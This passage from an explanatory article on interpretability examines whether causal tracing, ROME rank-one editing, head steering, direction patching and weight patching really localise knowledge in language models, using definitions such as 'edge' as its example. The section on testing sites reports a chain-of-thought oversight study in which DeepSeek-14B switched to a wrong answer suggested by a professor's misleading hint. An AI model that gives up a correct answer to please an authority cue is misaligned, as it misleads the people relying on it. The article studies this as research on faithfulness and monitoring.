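Word order is a bigger obstacle to averaging across definitions. "Ruminant" comes after "tall", "long-necked" and "spotted", so its state can include information from all three, whereas "boundary" comes before "surface" and can't include information from it. Both words name the broader class, but averaging their states would combine one that may hold much of the definition's meaning with one that can't. It would be better to average definitions separately for each order of roles.

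### Testing a site on new prompts

A grid with hundreds of cells will usually contain some that look promising by chance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations seemed faithful on the data that produced them but failed to generalise. A recent search for the effect of a misleading hint had the same problem.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. To find where this hint took effect, they copied states from runs without it into runs with it. They measured recovery as

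R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

where m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the suggested one, and they limited R to values between 0 and 1. They compared 33 questions on which the hint had changed the answer with 33 matched questions on which it had not. A useful site should recover more in the changed cases.

Their scan covered six layers and 24 token positions, or 144 cells, and found sites where the changed cases recovered more than the controls. But when they patched the selected sites together, the changed cases recovered less. The same happened when they chose sites using some of the changed cases and tested them on others. The scan was the only one of seven tests to give a positive result.

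Chance alone can produce a positive scan. Suppose no cell has a real effect and each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors were independent, the best of 144 cells would show a difference of about 0.26 on average. Errors in neighbouring cells are probably related, which lowers this figure, but the best cell would still tend to look better than it is.

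The failed tests mean that the scan gave no good reason to believe in the sites it found. They don't show that the hint has no compact mechanism. They also don't show that the mechanism was weaker in the changed cases, because Li and colleagues caution that the denominator of R varied between questions, sometimes in sign, and that limiting R to 1 hid differences among the strongest recoveries.

For definitions, this suggests that the experimenter should fix the kind of damage, the measure, the window, the roles and the smallest effect that counts before running any traces. The experimenter would then select sites using one set of concepts and test the same sites on another. All the wordings of one concept should stay in the same set, or the test would include near copies of the prompts used to select the sites. A harder test would also replace "is often referred to as:" with a different template.

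Testing on new prompts guards against chance results but not against effects that the architecture guarantees. Restoring the final token's last state would recover the answer in any model and on any set of definitions, so the experimenter also needs control sites. An early MLP effect at "boundary" can be compared with the effect of restoring the same layers at other damaged words in the definition. Attention at the final token should be compared across layers at that same token. If layer 16 brings in information that the answer needs, the values in the final token's row should rise more at that layer than at a randomly chosen one, when measured on definitions that were not used to choose layer 16.

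## Testing a location by editing the model there

Even when a trace gives the same result on new prompts, it measures only the effect of copying activations, whereas lasting knowledge must be in the weights. Editing the weights therefore seemed like a good way to confirm a trace. If a trace points to the MLPs in a few middle layers, and a small change to one of them makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, this would naturally suggest that the MLP stored the Space Needle's location.

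Meng and colleagues tested their traces this way with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes facts very reliably, but it also works in layers where the trace shows little effect, and later studies found that other kinds of edit can succeed almost anywhere.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME changes the second weight matrix, W, of a single MLP. In Meng and colleagues' account of storage, W is a lookup table that returns the value Wk for a key vector k. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k* that identifies the Space Needle and a value v* that leads the model to answer "Paris".

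To get the key, ROME puts short random texts in front of the subject, runs the model on each, and reads the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. It averages these vectors so that the key depends less on the text before the subject.

Before changing any weights, ROME gets the value by searching for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that same token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing.

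Finally, ROME calculates a new matrix:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records how keys usually vary, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, hence "rank one". With the key k*, the new matrix returns exactly v*. With any other key k, the output shifts by

(v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The last fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0 for another landmark, the edit doesn't change that landmark's output. If it is 0.5, the output moves half as far as the Space Needle's.

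The edit therefore works only if one token's vector identifies the subject, and a definition has no such token. An experimenter could treat "the boundary of a surface" as one long subject and take the key at "surface", but if the model hasn't combined the words by that layer, the key will mostly represent "surface". The edit might then also change the answer for "the middle of a surface". A key taken at "boundary" can't include "surface", because that word comes later. In early layers, the vector at the colon is probably much the same for every definition that ends in the same template.

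Changing a model's answer to one factual prompt is not a demanding test. On a set of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, compared with 22.2% before, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues also wanted edits to carry over to paraphrases and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any MLP in the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, successfully inserting a fact into one of them is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

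### Whether traces predict where edits work

Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace of a fact predicts which layer is best for editing that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, from a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For each fact, they made separate ROME edits at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored how far each edit raised the false answer's probability:

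rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

A score of 1 means that the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 1. They compared this score with the fact's tracing effect at the same layer, measured as the largest MLP effect at any token.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Their exact positions depend partly on the size of the tracing window, since smaller windows moved them towards the first and last layers. Edits in layers 4 to 9 still worked for these facts.

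Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero.

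ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects its failure at that layer, and scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for a trace to predict. But the trace was hardly more useful on a harder measure, how well the edit carried over to paraphrases. The layer explained 27.9% of the variation in that measure, and adding the trace raised the figure to 30.3%. Locating facts with a removal test, which sets MLP outputs to zero in an undamaged run, didn't help either.

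Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace, so Hase and colleagues tried four other goals. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, they tried to make the model give the answer from the noised run (tracing reversal), make "Spain" less likely (fact erasure) or make it more likely (fact amplification). For the fourth goal, fact forcing, they added noise to the university's name and edited the weights until the model answered "Spain" anyway. Fact forcing is the closest match to causal tracing, which also recovers the right answer from a noisy subject.

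The table gives the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that the layer explained, first alone and then together with the trace.

| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and trace | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
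| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The largest gain from adding the trace is 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning. Even in that case, always picking an early-to-middle layer works better than using the trace to choose one.

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing reveal different things, not that the traces are wrong. A trace shows where activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, and an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

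This is a reasonable defence of tracing, but if the two methods test different things, a successful edit can't confirm a trace either. Traces may still help somewhat in choosing a token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere. Hase and colleagues add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for this.

### Steering random attention heads

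ROME might be a special case, because it edits MLPs and the traces had at least pointed to MLPs. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a different kind of site and a broader behaviour, the model's truthfulness on questions that people often get wrong.

One study first repeated an earlier method on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. It trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's output to predict whether an answer was true. It then steered the model using the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, adding to each head's output a vector pointing from its average output on false answers towards its average on true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful. Repeating the steering with each of 16 random sets of 16 heads had a much smaller effect, often barely noticeable.

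The steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe would also get a poor vector. That makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that truthfulness sits in the chosen heads. To avoid this problem, Wang and Veitch used pairs of true and false answers to optimise the change to each set of heads. Changing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but changing the random heads often worked as well too.

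They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each control the behaviour, then controlling it from one head doesn't show that the model represents truthfulness there.

The single-head result may be slightly less local than it sounds. In Wang and Veitch's formula, the trained edit writes only through the chosen head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so it can respond to information that the chosen head lacks. The original argument still fails, because the optimised edit at the probe-selected heads could also respond to information from other heads.

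The need for a control carries over from the study to causal tracing. An edit at a traced site is evidence for that site only if an equally well-optimised edit elsewhere does worse. However, the study doesn't test causal tracing itself, and truthfulness is a much broader target than the location of one landmark.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

An edit can also succeed on the experimenter's prompt but fail on others that express the same knowledge. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer about whom a person with a toothache should see from a dentist to a lawyer. The edited model still gives a dentist as the answer for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". After another edit, the model gives Rome as the capital of Canada but still completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

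On larger sets of facts, ROME changed at least 96% of the target answers in GPT-2 XL but did much worse on reversed statements and related wordings. Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular tokens rather than knowledge of a fact.

The reversed statements are weaker evidence than the synonyms, because a model could learn "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. An edit to one then needn't affect the other, even if the experimenter made it in the right place. Synonyms matter more for definitions, because different definitions of one concept may share no words. An edit that doesn't carry over from "toothache" to "tooth pain" is unlikely to carry over from "the boundary of a surface" to a differently worded definition of "edge".

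Niu and colleagues also criticise the wider idea of knowledge neurons, that a few MLP neurons hold a given fact. They applied the method for finding such neurons to grammar in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in every plural determiner-noun pair they tested.

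Switching off the identified neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural, even though the localisation was excellent by the usual standard. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word often precedes plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. For facts, editing such neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

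Niu and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that better mechanistic understanding may not help researchers change a model's behaviour. They think the understanding has been too narrow, because ROME edits only MLPs even though causal tracing had also shown a role for attention.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism by which an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Their argument starts with a finer version of activation patching. Instead of copying a component's whole activation, the experimenter copies only its value along one direction, v:

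patched activation = old activation + (p_source − p_old) × v

Here v has length 1, and each p is how far an activation extends along v.

A toy network shows how this can mislead. It has three hidden units and should simply output its input x. The first unit holds x, the second always holds 0, and the third holds x. The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

So the network normally uses only the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect it, but its value never changes. If we patch a run with x = 1 using the value from a run with x = 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, the patch adds 2 to each of them. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

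The patch produces exactly the right answer without changing the only unit the network uses. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant".

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in the MLP's inner activations at the subject's last token, so that patching along it would change one answer into the other. This often worked, but it stopped working when they removed the part of each direction that the MLP's output matrix W maps to zero. Patching the MLP's entire inner activation also had almost no effect. This suggests that the directions worked by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

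The link to ROME takes two lines of algebra. Suppose that u is the MLP's inner activation at the subject's last token. After the patch, the MLP outputs

Wu + (p_source − p_old) × Wv

An edit of the form W_new = W + abᵀ gives the same output as the patch at that token if a = (p_source − p_old) × Wv and bᵀu = 1. Every patch along one direction therefore has a matching rank-one edit, even if the patch works through a dormant pathway. Unlike the patch, the edit acts at every token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions. This correspondence between patches and edits could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked in so many layers.

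The full version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), more cautiously calls the edits "approximately equivalent" to the patches. With either wording, the argument shows that an edit can succeed without finding a stored fact, but not that ROME's successful edits generally work this way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore, can reject good explanations. In the toy network, they apply the test to the third unit, which determines the output. Patching what is left of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

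That calculation, however, leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. The patching formula rescales it to length 1, which makes the output 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so this toy network is too simple for the test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

Their objection to the factual experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could produce one chosen answer, and that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. This weakens the claim that methods for finding directions are generally prone to illusions. It weakens the argument about editing much less, because ROME also optimises its value vector for one fact at a time.

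Makelov and colleagues still accept patching along directions in some cases. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, patching along a direction in the final token's hidden state after layer 8 flipped 74.8% of the model's predictions. It still flipped 63.1% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name-copying heads. They recommend searching for directions in hidden states, because later layers can get information from the patched position only through the patched state.

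### Weights that start a signal and states that carry it

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead patches the weights themselves, because a component can matter in an activation patch by gathering or amplifying a signal from earlier components, even if its own weights don't produce that signal.

They compare two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version with further training that follows instructions better. Both models receive the same input. The experimenter copies the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, then measures how much of the trained model's internal response to the instruction comes back. If F is the strength of that response, then

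weight effect = (F with copied weights − F in base model) / (F in trained model − F in base model)

They also calculate an activation effect by copying the component's activation instead of its weights. Suppose training changed an early neuron so that it detects an instruction, and an unchanged attention head later passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation can bring back the response, because that activation already contains the signal, but copying its weights does nothing, because they are the same in both models.

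Sun and colleagues used these two measures to describe a hierarchy in which candidate sources are in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route their signals, and later components turn the result into a response. They also used the scores to decide how to merge specialised models, which gave the best average performance among the methods they compared.

The method finds only what causes the difference between two models. Weights that did not change during further training score zero, even if the model would lose the ability without them. The main test copies one component at a time, so it can miss two changes that work only together, just as restoring one content word can miss the joint effect of "boundary" and "surface".

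Aljaafari and colleagues' study of definitions provides a suitable pair of models, the original GPT-J and the version they fine-tuned on the reverse dictionary task. Weight patching between the two could show which changes made the model better at the task. It would probably reveal less about where GPT-J stores the concept of an edge, since the model must have learned most of that before fine-tuning.

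### Three meanings of "localised"

Much of the disagreement in these studies comes from the word "localised", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that a probe can read the knowledge from a few units, that changing the activations of a few units changes the answer, or that a limited change to a few weights alters the knowledge while leaving other knowledge alone. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

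| Experiment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Restoring states to trace a fact | Whether the states are causally effective |
| Rewriting a fact with ROME | Whether the fact is editable at that layer |
| Comparing traces and edits in GPT-J | Whether causally effective layers are the most editable |
| Steering heads chosen with probes | Whether heads from which truth is recoverable have special causal effects |
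| Switching off grammar neurons in BERT | Whether the neurons are causally effective |
| Testing ROME on synonyms | Whether the fact is editable, or only one wording of it |
| Patching along a trained direction | Whether a causally effective direction is one the model normally uses |
| Weight patching | Whether a component's weights are causally effective, or only its activation |

Xu and colleagues could recover a concept's category from the model's state at the end of a description. On any prompt, editing the final token's last-layer state can also change the model's output.

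In the third sense, the final token can't be a location. Each cell in a trace has a token and a layer, but all tokens share a layer's weights. The MLP in layer 20 uses the same weights at "boundary", at "surface" and at the final colon, so the model might store a concept in layer 20 but can't store one at the final token.

An editor such as ROME can still target the colon by taking its key there, but the result would depend heavily on the layer. A key from an early layer would probably be too general, as explained above. By a late layer, the state may already contain the answer, so the key could just indicate that the model is about to say "edge". An edit with that key might make the model replace "edge" with "rim" in any prompt. It would then succeed on "the boundary of a surface" and every rewording of it without changing how the model gets from a definition to a concept. To detect this,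 the experimenter would have to test prompts that lead to "edge" without defining it, such as a sentence about the edge of a table.
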